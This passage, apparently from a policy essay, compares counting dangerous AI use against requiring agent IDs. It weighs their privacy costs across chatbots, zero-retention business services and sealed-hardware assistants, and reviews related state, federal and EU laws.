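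Under this method, closing the private assistant oddly lowers the total in the table by a million, although 4 million conversations become readable to the company. The method also makes identity look better than it should, because it attributes the provider's reading of conversations to telemetry. A provider that attached an ID to every agent would still scan for abuse, so an identity law would not spare people that reading.

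Counting only what each policy would add fixes this, because classifiers that run under both are no reason to prefer either. The additions would still include new uses of existing labels, such as the tally for the authorities that the man with the translator objected to, and any conversations that staff read to check the classifier.

The problem is that companies keep changing the starting point. Suppose a law made providers keep prompts for 30 days so that auditors could check the counts. In July 2026 it would not have lengthened retention for business users of Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic was already keeping their prompts for that long. By late November Anthropic had a temporary exception for some of those customers, and the same law would have ended it. If a company expands its scanning one year and a legislature adds a reporting duty the next, each step looks small. The method also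 ignores scanning that companies might later have stopped without the law.

Including the services that a duty would rule out captures part of that loss. A conversation that becomes readable because a private service closed is as exposed as one that a company starts scanning. But nobody knows which services would close, so opponents of a law could blame it for any private product that failed to appear, even one that would never have made money.

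Gloria Z thinks there may be no such loss. She regards mass surveillance in the name of AI governance as one of the worst possible failures, but she says we may not have to choose between privacy and verification, because sealed software can run safety filters without anyone collecting chats. She adds that companies already have commercial reasons to build such systems. If she is right and the law accepts a sealed counter, the figure in the bottom right of the table stays hypothetical.

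Whichever method someone uses to assess inspection should also apply to identity. Someone assessing an identity law could count every link between a person and an AI service, including the account records that providers already hold. They could count only new links, such as the one that lets an airline recognise an agent, or those links plus the loss of anonymous agents. Counting everything read for telemetry but only the new links from identity would decide the comparison in identity's favour in advance.

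For a choice about services that exist today, the fairest measure is how much inspection a policy adds. A legislature writing a rule that will last for years should also count the private services the rule would prevent. The total amount of inspection is the right figure for someone deciding whether to type a secret into a chatbot, because what would have happened under another policy makes no difference to her.

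### A consumer chatbot

On an ordinary chatbot, counting dangerous use requires very little extra reading by software. It requires some extra reading by people, because checking the count for a rare category means opening flagged conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

An ID adds almost nothing while the chatbot only answers questions. If someone asks how to grow a pathogen, the reply goes only to that person, so no outsider sees the ID, and the provider already knows which account asked. The ID becomes useful when the model acts on the outside world, as in the earlier example of an agent probing a hospital's network. Of the two, only a count gives the authorities information about dangerous advice, but an ID can give them a suspect when an agent does something dangerous.

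### A business with zero retention

A provider can include these customers in a count without reading anything more, but it can't go back to check the flags. It would have to get the error rates from another source, such as the customers' own reviews.

Identity fits this setting better than any other. He and colleagues report that leading vendors of identity software already register every agent and link it to a responsible person or organisation, so a large company may already have the records. Agent IDs would let outsiders use them too. If a company's agent floods a supplier with orders, the supplier can report the ID and the company can find the employee or the fault.

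Agent IDs also give the supplier new information. Since the same ID appears on each of an agent's calls, the supplier could notice that one agent had started asking about a rare chemical every Tuesday. A company that bought zero retention to keep its research private might object to that more than to an anonymous count.

### An assistant in sealed hardware

If a count leaves the sealed area only as a noisy total, no additional person reads the conversations. But counting still uses them in a way the user may have chosen the service to avoid. In Meta's Incognito Chat, for example, a label would have to be kept after the request that produced it had ended.

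An ID adds nothing while the assistant only talks to its user. Once it books a table or searches the web, a traceable ID could reduce privacy more than a count of dangerous uses would. These services use relays and anonymous credentials so that the company can't tell who is asking, but tracing requires that somebody can. A partial identifier naming only the model would be harmless, but nobody could use it to trace the user. A divided record like China's would keep the user's name from the restaurant and the provider, but it would still make the user traceable, which the service was built to prevent.

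| Deployment | What a count adds | What an identity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | A rate for each kind of danger, at the cost of some human checking | Nothing for advice, and a path to the user when an agent harms an outsider |
| Business with zero retention | The same rate, without any stored text to check it against | A path to the customer, whose own logs may explain what happened, and a trail that its suppliers can follow |
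| Assistant in sealed hardware | A noisy total, if the provider builds a sealed counter | Nothing while it only chats, and a route to a hidden user once it acts |

The method of counting matters most for the sealed assistant. If the law accepts a sealed total, little privacy is lost, even by the broadest measure. If the law requires the provider to be able to open flagged conversations, the service can't continue in its present form.

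### Does any law require a count?

No law in force appears to require a regular count of how often people seek help with weapons or cyberattacks. The closest requirement is the California rule described in the opening section, under which companion chatbot operators must report their crisis referrals each year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* also requires the state's suicide-prevention office to post data from these reports on its website, so the public will be able to compare operators. The section doesn't mention encrypted services or make an exception for them.

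A sealed companion chatbot could probably comply by detecting suicidal thoughts inside the sealed area, showing the referral and releasing a total. But the section requires operators to report "the number of times" they made a referral, and it is unclear whether a noisy figure would do. For a small operator with 12 referrals a year, the noise could be a large share of the total. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, advises operators that they will need logs good enough to tally referrals accurately and may have to renegotiate supplier contracts. A company whose supplier keeps no records would therefore have to change its arrangements.

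Oregon law similarly requires operators to report crisis-referral data to the state health authority, according to Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*.

Another California bill combines a reporting duty with a requirement that could rule out private services. According to the California Assembly's analysis, a chatbot would have to stop replying after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the message in context and decided what to do. The operator would also have to send the state an annual report. A sealed service could supply the report, but it couldn't let a moderator read the message without opening the conversation.

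California has also moved towards identifying the users of companion chatbots. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that an act signed in September requires operators to determine each user's age by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. An adult who does not prove her age may therefore have to accept a child's settings.

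Laws on the most powerful models require information about events. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

The federal bills follow the same pattern. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines catastrophic risk as a threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong essay, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require no harm to have occurred. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office,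 describes a separate bill that covers dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Neither description mentions usage counts or encrypted services.

An incident report could easily omit everything in the March table. If the model refused most of the biological-weapons requests and answered the rest harmlessly, the company might have no incident to report, but the rate of those requests would still interest a regulator.

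Recent state legislation suggests that a bill requiring providers to count dangerous AI use would struggle to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have made little progress, while modest ones that match what the industry already does have become law. No company publishes counts of weapons-related use, so requiring them would go beyond current practice. Legislators would also have to decide whether to exempt encrypted services, as the EU's temporary scanning rules do. If they did, anyone trying to avoid the count could switch to an exempt service.

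### Using both

Agent IDs can produce statistics without anyone reading prompts. If agents showed an ID at banks, for example, each bank could count the transfers they made. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, expect such summaries to show governments how far agents operate in high-risk settings. But the counts would measure only activity, because a bank can't tell from an ID whether a transfer is fraudulent.

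A government could use a count to decide where the benefits of requiring IDs outweigh the drawbacks. If the cyberattack count doubled, it might require IDs only from agents that use network-scanning services. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission uses a similar threshold. According to Chan and colleagues, it collects personal information about traders whose transactions exceed a certain size.

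The two systems should not share a database. A provider that stored the label "biological weapons" beside an agent's ID would recreate the list of mostly innocent suspects described earlier. The provider can keep the ID for use when outsiders report harm, and discard the label after adding it to the total.

### What an investigator would still want to read

An ID shows an investigator whose agent acted, but not why. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, its user may have told it to, a hidden instruction on a web page may have hijacked it, or the model may have made a mistake. In the Chinese system, the record of a signed proof shows that a particular agent made a particular call, but usually only the conversation can show whether the user was a thief or a victim. In the scam-call example, too, the police go to the providers for logs, possibly with a warrant.

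A medical agent that could make a catastrophic error has to leave an audit trail, and that trail may contain intimate details about patients. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a paradox.

Identity still exposes far fewer conversations to a reader. If one in 100,000 of the March provider's 200 million interactions led to an investigation, investigators would read about 2,000 of them, each after somebody had reported harm, and no classifier would have to examine the rest for that purpose. But nobody knows in advance which 2,000 will be needed, so the provider has to keep logs of all 200 million for as long as complaints take to come in.

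With telemetry, by contrast, software has to read all 200 million but can delete each one within seconds. Identity is better for someone who fears classification, but a count with immediate deletion is safer than an ID backed by 30 days of logs if the worry is a leak, a subpoena or a court order like the one in the *New York Times* case.

Customers could hold the logs, as some of the business safeguards already allow. That works when a bank is investigating its own agent, but a fraudster would delete his copy, so the logs investigators most need are the least likely to be kept. An ID without logs would still help in some of these cases, since the victim of a scam call remembers the call and has a record of the payment, and may be missing only the scammer's name.
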